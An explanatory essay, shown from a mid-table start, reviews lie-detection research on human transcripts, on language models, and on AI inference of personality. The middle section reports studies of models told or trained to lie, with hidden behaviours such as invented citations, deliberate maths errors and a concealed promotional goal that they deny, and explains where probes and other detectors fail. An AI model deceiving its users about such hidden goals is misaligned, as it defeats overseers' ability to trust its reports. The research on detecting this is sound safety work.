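| Probe | 74.8% | 87.4% | 94.3% |

The columns describe tasks of different difficulty, so the human score is comparable only with the others in its own column. Choosing between two statements is easier because one of them must be a lie. Under the assumptions that give an accuracy of Φ(g/2) on single statements, accuracy on unrelated pairs is Φ(g/√2). A probe that classifies 74.8% of single statements correctly should therefore get about 83% of such pairs right. The remaining four or five points could come from comparing people with themselves, which removes differences in how they usually talk, but 159 pairs are too few to be sure. By the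 same formula, ChatGPT's 69.2% on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single statements, still well above the human score.

The probe also did better than the models Miah and colleagues tried on these transcripts, the best of which reached 67.9%. But they did not use separate models for claims of liking and claims of dislike, and separating them makes a large difference.

When the blogger trained the probe on claims of liking and tested it on claims of dislike, or the other way round, it did significantly worse than chance. A real lie detector should do better than chance in both cases, and one that had learned only irrelevant quirks of one set should score about 50%. A score below 50% means the probe had learned something that reverses between the two sets. The speakers' real feelings reverse in this way, because someone who really likes a person is honest when claiming to like them and lying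 when claiming to dislike them.

The blogger concludes that the probe detects hidden feelings. In the activations, statements of honest liking were the most positive, followed by false liking, false dislike and honest dislike. People who pretend to like someone seem to sound slightly less warm than people who mean it.

Another possible explanation is that people like and dislike different kinds of acquaintance, such as best friends and former bosses, and mention different facts about them. A probe that detected which kind of acquaintance the speaker was describing would show the same reversal without detecting any leaked emotion. The ranking by positivity supports the blogger's explanation but doesn't rule this one out.

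The 94.3% result has a related problem, and the blogger calls it provisional. For each pair, the probe also received the speaker's other two statements, with labels showing which was the lie. Suppose one of these is a false claim to dislike Bob. The speaker must then like Bob, so if one of the two new statements is also about Bob, it must be the honest one. A model that recognised Bob could then pick the honest statement without detecting any sign of lying. To test for this, the blogger asked the model to match statements about the same person. It succeeded for 21 of 79 speakers, slightly fewer than the 26 expected by chance. This suggests that the model wasn't using this shortcut, but the blogger acknowledges that the test may not rule it out.

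Even in the 74.8% result, the probe labelled about a quarter of the honest statements as lies. In the paired test, it was right for 92.5% of women's pairs and 82% of men's, and for 92% of white speakers' pairs and 82.5% of Black speakers'. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a large one.

### What a model is trained to do

Writers' feelings influence their words, so information about those feelings can help a base model predict the next word, even if nobody labels the feelings. A chatbot is further trained to answer people, and its answer to "Is this a lie?" may not use all the information in its activations.

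The 18-point gap between the probe and ChatGPT fits this idea, but each half of the probe had also learned from about 140 labelled statements from the same database, while ChatGPT was only asked for its judgment. A classifier based on word frequencies, with no language model, also beat ChatGPT after learning from those labels. The probe's lead of almost 11 points over that classifier is better evidence that next-word prediction stores something useful.

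Researchers could test whether conversational training makes a difference by fitting the same probe to one model before and after that training. They could also give the chatbot the same labelled examples and measure how much of the gap remains.

Some direct evidence shows that models can contain information they barely use in their answers. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told four models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time were true, compared with 3% to 6% normally. The readings from truth probes shifted in the same direction. But when Ghosh removed the activation patterns that the probes relied on, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0% to 13%, so the answers depended mostly on something else. The experiment tested models' own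 answers, not their judgments of people, but it shows that a successful probe doesn't reveal how a model reaches its answer.

The choice of labels matters as much as what the language model was trained to do. The regression in the Miami experiment was fitted only to separate honest statements from dishonest ones, and it did so using a different variable that happened to match the labels. If the database had contained only claims of liking, nobody could have discovered this from the accuracy score.

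### What would a general lie detector need?

A general detector would have to learn from lies that have nothing in common except that the speakers don't believe what they say. Researchers would need honest and dishonest statements from the same people, on the same website, about things they know equally well. They would also need to vary topic and sentiment independently of honesty, as the Miami database does for sentiment by including both true and false statements of liking and dislike.

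Labels would have to record what people believed before they spoke. In their first German collection, Velutharambath and colleagues asked participants what they believed only after the participants had written their arguments. They later added a question before the writing task, because arguing for a claim can persuade the person arguing. When lies are embedded in an otherwise truthful account, the labels would also have to mark which passages are lies.

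The most informative test would leave entire topics, languages and groups of people out of training, then check that accuracy is above chance on each one. FLAN-T5 failed a small version of this test, but it had only two kinds of statement to learn from. A model trained on dozens of kinds might find a cue to lying that they share. The results of Velutharambath and colleagues suggest there may be no such cue, in which case more data of the same sort would not help.

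### Can earlier statements by the same person help?

As an easier approach, the blogger suggests comparing a new statement with earlier ones that investigators know to be true or false. The paired test is meant to imitate this, but in that test exactly one of the two statements is known to be a lie, whereas an investigator who compares a new statement with a known truth may be looking at two truths.

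We can estimate how much this matters from the 87.4% result, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. If the investigator has one known truth and judges a new statement only by the difference between the two scores, accuracy falls to about 72%, slightly below the probe's 74.8% on single statements. Using the average score of a very large number of known truths would raise accuracy to about 79%. Earlier statements could therefore help, but by much less than the difference between 74.8% and 87.4%.

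In *A Personal Model of Trumpery*, Van Der Zee, Poppe and colleagues (2021) built a detector for one person. They used 469 tweets that Donald Trump sent as president in early 2018, with fact-checks by *The Washington Post* as labels. Their model used 13 word and punctuation features and correctly classified 74% of 484 tweets from the previous three months. Calling every tweet correct would have scored 77%, but the model could partly distinguish incorrect tweets from correct ones. It identified 68% of the incorrect tweets and wrongly flagged 25% of the correct ones, with an AUC of 0.79.

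Van Der Zee and colleagues then fitted each of the feature lists from 24 earlier models to the same tweets. The best reached 69%, and one based on research into hotel reviews got 52%. The personal model's five-point lead may reflect Trump's own habits, but it may also come from choosing features that suited political tweets in general.

The labels came from newspapers that had checked the president's statements for their own reasons. Very few people get that much attention, so such labels are hard to get. The checks showed whether a tweet was wrong, but not whether Trump knew it was. For example, longer tweets were more often incorrect, and word count alone predicted which tweets were incorrect with 64% accuracy, but a longer tweet simply has more room for mistakes.

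Investigators can often confirm some of an ordinary person's true statements from documents or other witnesses. Known lies are harder to find. The blogger suggests asking the person to tell some, but a lie told on request may differ from one told to avoid prison. A sample lie of the wrong kind could also make the detector less accurate, because in the Miami data the same speaker's false claims of liking and of disliking differed from true ones in roughly opposite ways.

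## Can the same methods tell when an AI system is lying?

The probe in the Miami experiment used the activations of a model processing another speaker's words. When a language model makes the statement itself, researchers can examine the speaker's own activations. They can also ask the model the same question many times, with and without a reason to lie. But they first have to show that the model believes something other than what it says, which is harder than with people. An experimenter who tells a volunteer to deny taking a wallet can be fairly sure the volunteer remembers taking it.

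### What counts as a lie?

Researchers who build these detectors often define lying without requiring an intent to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. By this definition, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to give the answer by reflex.

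In practice, a model's belief usually means the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a different one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes cases where this test misleads. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. That contradicts what Gemini normally says, but they think the prompt had changed its belief. In another case, Gemini played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It described the agent's posture and steady voice as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction with no intent to fool anyone.

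A process that isn't deceitful can still produce an output that describes deceit. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a hypothetical program that tosses one coin to decide whether its output says it committed insider trading, and another to decide whether the output says it admitted this to the user. Some outputs will describe a cover-up, but the program has no knowledge to hide.

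### How the detectors work

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it lied. But a model that lied once may lie again, and some models give unreliable answers about themselves. Cooney and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier studies had used, 22 questions about its goals and training. It made four false confessions, including one to having a hidden objective.

A second method compares the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no". The model calculates both whichever answer it gives, and a lie may shift the balance between them. Cooney and colleagues tested a version that involves asking the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, then fitting a classifier to the differences in probability.

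Probes look for signs of lying in a model's activations, and the study includes two. The first, here called the statement probe, learns from factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, uses the activations at the point where the model answers "did you lie?" It can work even if that answer is false, as long as the activations differ between lying and honest models.

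In the last method, a second model judges the first model's written reasoning, if there is any. This can be very effective when the reasoning mentions the lie, but written reasoning does not always accurately describe how a model reached its answer.

### The "Did you lie?" study

In the first part of the study, Cooney and colleagues told 31 models to lie when answering trivia questions. The models ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all were open-weight, so anyone can download them and record their activations. The researchers used 64 prompts for lying, including direct orders, pressure and role-play, and 64 that encouraged honesty. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

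Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing scores 0.5. All four detectors generally worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, though there were large exceptions. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested, but 0.82 on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 4B. The judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on four older models that don't write out their reasoning, so part of its improvement comes from having more text to read from newer models.

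For the second part, the researchers trained 13 models to lie, starting from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each model had one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, making deliberate mistakes in maths questions asked in English, or assuming that the user is a woman, and had also learned to deny it. To create each model, the researchers gave a Qwen model written instructions for the behaviour and collected its answers, which another model lightly edited. They then trained Qwen on the edited answers without the instructions.

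To check the models' beliefs, the researchers discarded conversations in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also set new tasks that used the belief indirectly. One model translated "I went to the bakery" into French with *allée*, the form for a female speaker, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On tasks like this, the gender models based on Qwen 3.5 behaved as intended 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time.

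The table shows median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: told to lie | Balanced accuracy: trained to lie | AUC: told to lie | AUC: trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge still scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. But it had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had kept only conversations in which the model's reasoning revealed what it believed.

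### Why did the scores fall?

Part of the problem was the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each of the three detectors in the table would flag 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests. The statement probe had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it scored a trained lie higher than an honest answer in three out of four pairs, yet at that threshold its classifications were barely better than guessing. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, even the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean it caught only about 31% of the lies.

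Earlier work also had problems with thresholds. The original study reported that the statement probe caught at least 96% of role-play lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting what they believe was an error in that study's code. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports 86.7% from another reproduction.

To test whether training caused these failures, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 model the written instructions for the gender behaviour. The statement probe and the answer probabilities still scored about 0.5, so they fail on this kind of lie whether or not it comes from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 with the instructions but did worse on the trained versions, which suggests that training caused the decline. The researchers had fitted a new probe to each trained model, using lies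 that the same model told on request, so the decline can't come from using a probe made for a different model. These probes still missed many of the lies that came from training.

This is good evidence that success in detecting requested lies does not guarantee success with trained ones, but it isolates the effect of training for only one detector and one kind of behaviour. Training may also have only a modest effect on how well the detector ranks answers. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUC was 0.90 to 0.93 with the instructions. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a chart in the study that it was about 0.83 on the trained gender models.

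The failures may occur because probes learn to detect something about the instruction. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models play characters such as a flat-earther, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's normal answer. The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUC of 0.90 when the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true ones followed an ordinary prompt. When both followed the character's prompt, the AUC fell to 0.33, meaning the probe usually rated the true answer as less honest.

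In another test, the prompt asked for a sum in square brackets, and the researchers supplied a wrong answer in the correct format and a right answer in the wrong format. The probe usually rated the wrong answer as more honest, apparently because it followed the formatting instruction. A model trained to lie has no instruction in its prompt to obey or disobey, so a probe that relies on obedience would have no signal to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe from examples that included instructions to answer falsely, and it reached 0.98 on the characters. They tested it on role-play, so it remains unclear whether it would detect lies from a model trained to lie.

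Wording can also mislead lie detectors. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where Llama 3.3 denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it had answered correctly elsewhere. Nearly all the lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply contained such a denial gave an AUC of 0.92 without using the model's activations. The researchers then compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all consisting of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On Llama, detectors based on the difference between honest and deceptive characters now did no better than random detectors. Another detector, based on the difference between questions a model can answer and questions nobody can answer, separated identically worded lies and truths on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

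### Do better probes solve the problem?

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, improved on the Did-You-Lie probe. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something earlier in the text. Their most flexible probe combines activations from six layers of the model across the whole final exchange. On the seven behaviours from the "Did you lie?" study, its median AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Simple one-layer probes trained on the same conversations reached 0.74 to 0.86, so the new design accounts for about half of the improvement or more.

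The two tests used different questions and different honest answers for comparison, and both included the models' written reasoning in the input. With the reasoning removed and an eighth model added, the new probe's median AUC was 0.91. Asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" did equally well. These probabilities can therefore contain the information needed to detect a lie even when the word the model chooses is false.

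The eighth model gives the best evidence that the probe detects more than wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to promote a fictional computing company to business customers, but not to users of the free version, and to deny having this goal. The denial is a lie when the model is talking to a business customer, but true when it is talking to a free user. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. However, the probe might be detecting that the hidden goal is active rather than that the model is lying about it.

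Results on the other models were weaker. At the same false-alarm rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies across all eight models, and 5% for the model that made deliberate mistakes in maths. Its AUC for that model rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal, in which case some of the answers counted as missed lies were not lies.

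They also tested probes on false statements that researchers had not trained into the models. Chinese models often repeat their government's position on politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest of six such models, the new probes had AUCs of at least 0.98. These figures may overstate how well the probes work, because the researchers left out 81% to 92% of the answers, which another model had not judged clearly true or clearly false. The truthful answers also came from just 2 to 22 questions per model, so differences in topic may have helped the probes separate them from the false ones.

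Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a lie detector as one of several tools in an audit and relying on it to establish what a model believes. The newer probes strengthen the case for using detectors in audits, but they still miss more than half of the lies at a low false-alarm rate, which is far too many to establish what a model believes. Al Zami and colleagues found a similar limit with other detectors and other lies. When they set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any of four models.

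### How far does the comparison with people go?

Much laboratory research on human lying also relies on lies told on request. For example, the students in Newman and colleagues' abortion studies were not lying to protect a secret, so a classifier that recognises their lies may fail on people who are.

In a small experiment, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with lies it told when a scenario only gave it an incentive. A probe trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on uninstructed ones, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on uninstructed lies. A probe trained on uninstructed lies scored 0.98 on instructed ones. This suggests that the two kinds of lie have much in common in this model. However, probes trained on instructed lies could not reliably identify the type of an uninstructed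 lie. When they had to distinguish between invention, omission and honesty, they recognised only 16% of the inventions.

The comparison with people no longer holds once researchers retrain the model. Asking a volunteer to lie changes their situation but leaves their memories and habits much the same. Training changes the model itself, and may change which claims it represents as true and how lying appears in its activations. So if a detector fails on lies a model was trained to tell, that doesn't show that a detector tested on volunteers would fail on criminal suspects.

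A successful lie detector for AI models would not give us one for people, because investigators cannot record the human equivalent of a model's activations or erase a suspect's memory of the first interview before questioning them again.

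## How well can AI infer personality from what people write and say?

AI systems can infer a little about people's personalities from their words. In most studies, their scores correlate between about 0.1 and 0.5 with the scores people give themselves on a questionnaire. At those correlations, an AI system would place 53% to 67% of people on the correct side of the median for a trait, compared with 50% for guessing. Two recent studies of general-purpose language models found correlations near opposite ends of the range for models not trained specifically to infer personality, and the reasons for the difference are only partly clear.

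### What the questionnaires measure

*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* describes openness as curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness as being organised and responsible, and extraversion as being sociable and energetic. Agreeable people are kind and cooperative, and people high in neuroticism often feel anxious or upset.

Researchers usually measure these traits by asking people how well certain statements describe them. The BFI-10, a short form of the Big Five Inventory, has two statements per trait, which people rate from 1 to 5. The extraversion statements are "is outgoing, sociable" and "is reserved". Agreeing with the second indicates low extraversion, so researchers subtract that answer from 6 before averaging the two. Someone who answers 4 and 2 gets (4 + (6 − 2)) / 2, or 4 out of 5.

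Self-reports are useful because people have seen themselves in many situations and know their own thoughts and feelings. But people can be wrong about themselves or try to look good. A model whose predictions closely match questionnaire scores may be reproducing people's self-image, including its mistakes.

Short questionnaires are also noisy. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) used one with two items per trait. Its reliability, estimated from how consistently people answered each pair, ranged from 0.32 for agreeableness to 0.70 for extraversion. Random error in the questionnaire limits any other measure's correlation with it to the square root of its reliability, so even a perfect measure of agreeableness would correlate with it at only 0.57. The real limit may be somewhat higher, because people answering carefully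 can still respond differently to two items that cover different sides of a trait.

### Trained and untrained models

The older method works like the trained lie detectors, except that the model learns to predict the writers' questionnaire scores. Other systems learn from digital traces, such as Facebook likes, instead of language.

Models trained to infer personality can also pick up shortcuts. One popular dataset labels people with Myers-Briggs types, an alternative to the Big Five that sorts people into categories. Models trained on it relied on people naming their own type in the text, according to PsyPost's *AI's personality reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds*.

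The newer method is zero-shot, meaning that the model isn't trained on labelled examples. A user gives a general-purpose model the text and asks it either to rate the author on each trait or to answer the questionnaire as the author would. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Facebook posts. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reports, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33. That would put 59% of people on the correct side of the median.

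Marengo and colleagues got weaker results with newer models. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o the posts of 1,214 Italian Facebook users. The correlations between the models' estimates and the users' questionnaire scores ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion, even after the estimates were averaged across both models, ten runs of each, and two years of posts. Correcting for measurement error in the questionnaire raised the range to between 0.18 and 0.31.

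### Two recent studies

The most encouraging zero-shot results come from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They gave seven commercial models material from more than 160 people and had the models answer personality questions as each person would. One group of people had said whatever came to mind, and the other had recorded daily video diaries.

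*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.415 between models' personality scores for the streams of thought and people's self-reports, which corresponds to placing about 64% of people on the correct side of the median. Averaging the seven models' scores gave the closest agreement with self-reports. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which suggests that they capture more than how people fill in a personality questionnaire.

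The University of Michigan's news article about the study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, reports that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family do. This comparison uses published figures for how closely other people's ratings usually agree with self-ratings. The article acknowledges that Wright and colleagues did not test the models against the participants' own friends and family. Also, when a friend's rating differs from a self-rating, the friend's may be the more accurate one.

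The samples were also small. With 160 people, a correlation of 0.415 for a single trait has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.54. Only some of these participants recorded streams of thought.

*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much less agreement. Four models scored transcripts of interviews with 555 US adults, 518 of whom had complete BFI-10 scores. Interviewers had asked about the previous day, a difficult situation in the person's life and how they were coping with it, and recent good and bad events.

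The highest correlation for a whole trait was 0.25, and the highest for a single questionnaire item, "tends to be lazy", was 0.27. The table shows the zero-shot results, with the detailed figures from the study's *Supplementary Analyses and Materials* (2025). The first two columns of figures show how closely repeated runs of one model agreed and how closely three different models agreed.

| Trait | Agreement between runs | Agreement between models | Correlation with self-report: GPT-4.1 mini | Correlation with self-report: other three models |
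|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Extraversion | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.11 to −0.05 |
| Openness | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

GPT-4.1 mini, the best of the four, had an average correlation of 0.10 across the five traits, about a quarter of the figure for the streams of thought.

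### Reliable scores with poor validity

The extraversion scores in the table are reliable but not valid. Zhu and colleagues tested reliability by having one model score the same 50 interviews three times, shuffling the parts of each interview between runs. They calculated an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between runs. For extraversion it was 0.97, so a person who got a high score once almost always got one again. But the correlation with self-reported extraversion was 0.04, so the scores had almost no relationship to how extraverted people considered themselves.

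Some of the agreement comes from averaging. Zhu, Jin and Coifman's *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, specifies a form of the statistic that describes the average of three runs. If the 0.81 for agreeableness was calculated this way, it corresponds to about 0.59 for a single run. The figures for extraversion and conscientiousness would barely change.

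One student's interview shows how a model can go wrong. She had just been through a week of recruitment events for a sorority, a US student club for women. These are GPT-5 mini's scores and her own:

| Trait | GPT-5 mini | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Agreeableness | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Neuroticism | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Openness | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Extraversion | 4.5 | 2.0 |

GPT-5 mini cited her many friends, enjoyment of group activities and talkative style to justify the high extraversion score. Zhu and colleagues think the model mistook an unusually social week for a lasting trait. Its explanation included a warning that recruitment week had strongly shaped her behaviour, but the model still gave her 4.5. Her own score comes from just two statements, so it could also be inaccurate.

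A model can score the same text consistently even if that text isn't typical of the person who wrote it. When Marengo and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro score the same year of posts repeatedly, single runs had intraclass correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. When they compared scores from two consecutive years of posts, averaged over the two models they tested, the correlations were only 0.44 to 0.60. Personality changes little in a year, so much of the difference between years probably comes from what people happened to post.

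Models can also agree with each other without being accurate. In the Facebook study, Gemini's and GPT-4o's scores, averaged over both years, correlated 0.58 to 0.83 with each other, far more strongly than either model's scores correlated with self-reports. The two models apparently interpret a text similarly, just as human judges can agree that an honest speaker looks like a liar.

### Why were the interview results so much worse?

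A noisier questionnaire and the lack of averaging explain only part of the gap. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same interviews, reports that the BFI-10's reliability in this sample ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Even if the reliability were 0.43 for every trait, correcting for it would raise GPT-4.1 mini's average correlation only from 0.10 to 0.16.

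Averaging several models helps most when their errors differ. If *k* equally good models correlate ρ with one another, averaging them multiplies their correlation with self-reports by

√(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ))

The factor is about 1.28 for seven models with ρ = 0.54, the lowest agreement between models in the table. Both corrections together would raise 0.10 to about 0.20, still less than half of 0.415. This estimate favours the interview study, because it corrects only that study's questionnaire for noise and assumes all seven models are as good as the study's best one.

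Zhu and colleagues also cleaned the transcripts in a way that may have removed useful information. They deleted punctuation and stopwords (common words that many older text-analysis programs ignore). The standard list they used includes "I", "but" and "not", so "I was not very nervous, but my wife was" becomes "nervous wife". In the 2026 study, they gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form, including the interviewer's questions. Its average correlation was 0.01, compared with 0.04 on the cleaned text. They had also changed the prompt slightly, but cleaning was evidently not the main problem for this model.

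Model weakness does not convincingly explain why the four models did worse than GPT-3.5 had on Facebook posts. Two of them were small, cheap versions of larger models, but all four were newer than GPT-3.5.

Prompting made little difference in the interview study. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step before scoring lowered its average correlation slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08. Step-by-step reasoning also reduced agreement between models, to a range of 0.11 to 0.34, perhaps because each model picked out different details. Like Wright and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues also had models answer the questionnaire as the person would, and correlations for single items ranged from −0.18 to 0.27. Unlike Wright and colleagues, they used only ten items and did not average over models.

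The interviews were also long enough. With only the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words they reached about 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, but the full interviews, which averaged almost 3,000 words, did no better.

What people talk about probably matters more. Someone describing a house fire or an illness may say a lot about the event and little about how they usually behave. People who say whatever comes to mind choose their own subjects, and that choice may reflect their personality. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the question matters. Prompts designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones because people's answers contained more information relevant to that trait.

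Follow-up questions might help for the same reason. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a language model talked with participants and then scored them, and its scores correlated 0.38 to 0.58 with those from a 50-item questionnaire. The study suggests that the model could ask for more detail when an answer was ambiguous. Participants rated the conversation and the questionnaire as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence of validity, because people may accept a description that would fit almost anyone.

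The questionnaire scores in the interview study may be part of the problem too. Conscientiousness averaged 2.74 and agreeableness 2.63 on the five-point scale, while *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives human averages of 3.55 and 3.66 on the Big Five Inventory. Conscientiousness scores also varied more than usual, with a standard deviation of 1.30 compared with 0.73. No model's extraversion scores correlated above 0.04 with self-reports, although extraversion was one of the easier traits to infer from Facebook posts.

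The participants came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, first-year students, and other adults. If the groups' average scores differed for reasons unrelated to how people talked, such as how each study recorded the answers, a zero-shot model would do badly even if it judged the people within each group well. Researchers could check this by calculating the correlations separately for each group.

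### How much does training help?

Training made the correlations much higher on these same interviews. In the 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues trained models on 414 of the participants and tested them on the other 104. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice with identical settings and fitted a simple regression to embeddings of the transcripts. The table shows each method's correlations with self-reports. The embedding results come from the best of four embedding models, and the zero-shot results cover all 518 participants.

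| Method | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Embeddings and regression | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, first run | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.39 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, second run | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.14 | 0.36 |

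A correlation of 0.72 would put about three quarters of people on the correct side of the median. But the figure comes from one test group of 104 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.80. The correlation for extraversion fell by more than half when the researchers simply repeated the training, so such results can be unstable.

The result may also partly reflect differences between the five groups. A model can easily tell a firefighter from a student by what they talk about. If the groups had different average scores, it could predict each person's group average without learning anything else about them. If differences between groups made up half of the variation in conscientiousness, this alone would produce a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

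One result fits this explanation. With a smaller embedding model, the correlation for conscientiousness averaged 0.58 after training on only 82 people, but 0.48 after training on all 414. A model needs few examples to tell firefighters from students, but more data should help it detect subtle signs of personality. Zhu and colleagues suggest the drop could also be because they did not tune the regression's settings for each sample size.

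Chawota and colleagues provide better evidence for training. They compared several scoring methods on a large set of written answers and found that zero-shot scores agreed least with self-reports and fine-tuned models agreed most, although every method showed some validity. Wigler and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.53 for a fine-tuned model in what appears to be the same research. They also list correlations of 0.37 for interview answers and about 0.40 for life stories, from two other projects that fine-tuned models on real text. Neither is higher than the zero-shot average for streams of thought, so training does not make up for every difference in the text.

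A trained model can also lose its advantage in a new setting. *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated recorded interviews with 685 people. Without any examples, the GPT models matched or beat a model built for the task.

Training may help mainly by teaching a model how a particular questionnaire relates to a particular kind of text. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict how the answers were evaluated, instead of how the writers rated themselves, the average correlation rose to 0.83. So models can learn to reproduce judgments of a text far more accurately than they can predict how its author will fill in a questionnaire. The gap is probably due partly to what people leave out when they write and partly to errors in their self-reports.

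Wigler and colleagues provide further evidence that models can recognise personality when the text expresses it strongly. They gave language models the real questionnaire results of 290 people and asked the models to write life stories for characters with those traits. A different model then scored the stories, and its scores correlated 0.75 with the original results. This is much higher than for text by real people, but the stories were written to express the traits. The writing and scoring models may also share stereotypes about how, say, an extravert talks.

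That experiment used HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five that includes honesty-humility, the trait closest to everyday ideas of good character. Honesty-humility was among the traits the scoring model recovered least well, relative to how consistently people answer the questionnaire.

### Do models rate people too favourably?

In the 2025 interview study, the four models gave more moderate and high scores, and fewer low ones, than the participants gave themselves, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Among the 518 people, up to 300 more scored high on these traits in the models' ratings than in their own. GPT-5 mini likewise rated the sorority student as more conscientious and agreeable than she rated herself, and as less neurotic.

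One possible cause is that chatbots fall back on a pleasant default personality when the text contains little evidence about personality. Chatbots' own answers to the Big Five questionnaire describe someone unusually agreeable, conscientious and calm. In *Effects of personality steering*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people. Wigler and colleagues also found that their scoring models had default personality ratings, which the information in the stories had to overcome.

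But self-reports in the interview study were unusually low, so almost any rater would have looked generous. The bias can also go the other way. In the Facebook study by Marengo and colleagues, both models rated people as less agreeable and less conscientious than they rated themselves, and somewhat more extraverted. Marengo and colleagues, who note that Peters and Matz saw a similar pattern with GPT-4, suggest that the models may misread certain cues or that people express themselves differently on Facebook. The prompt also labelled the points on the rating scale differently from the questionnaire, which could have shifted the scores.

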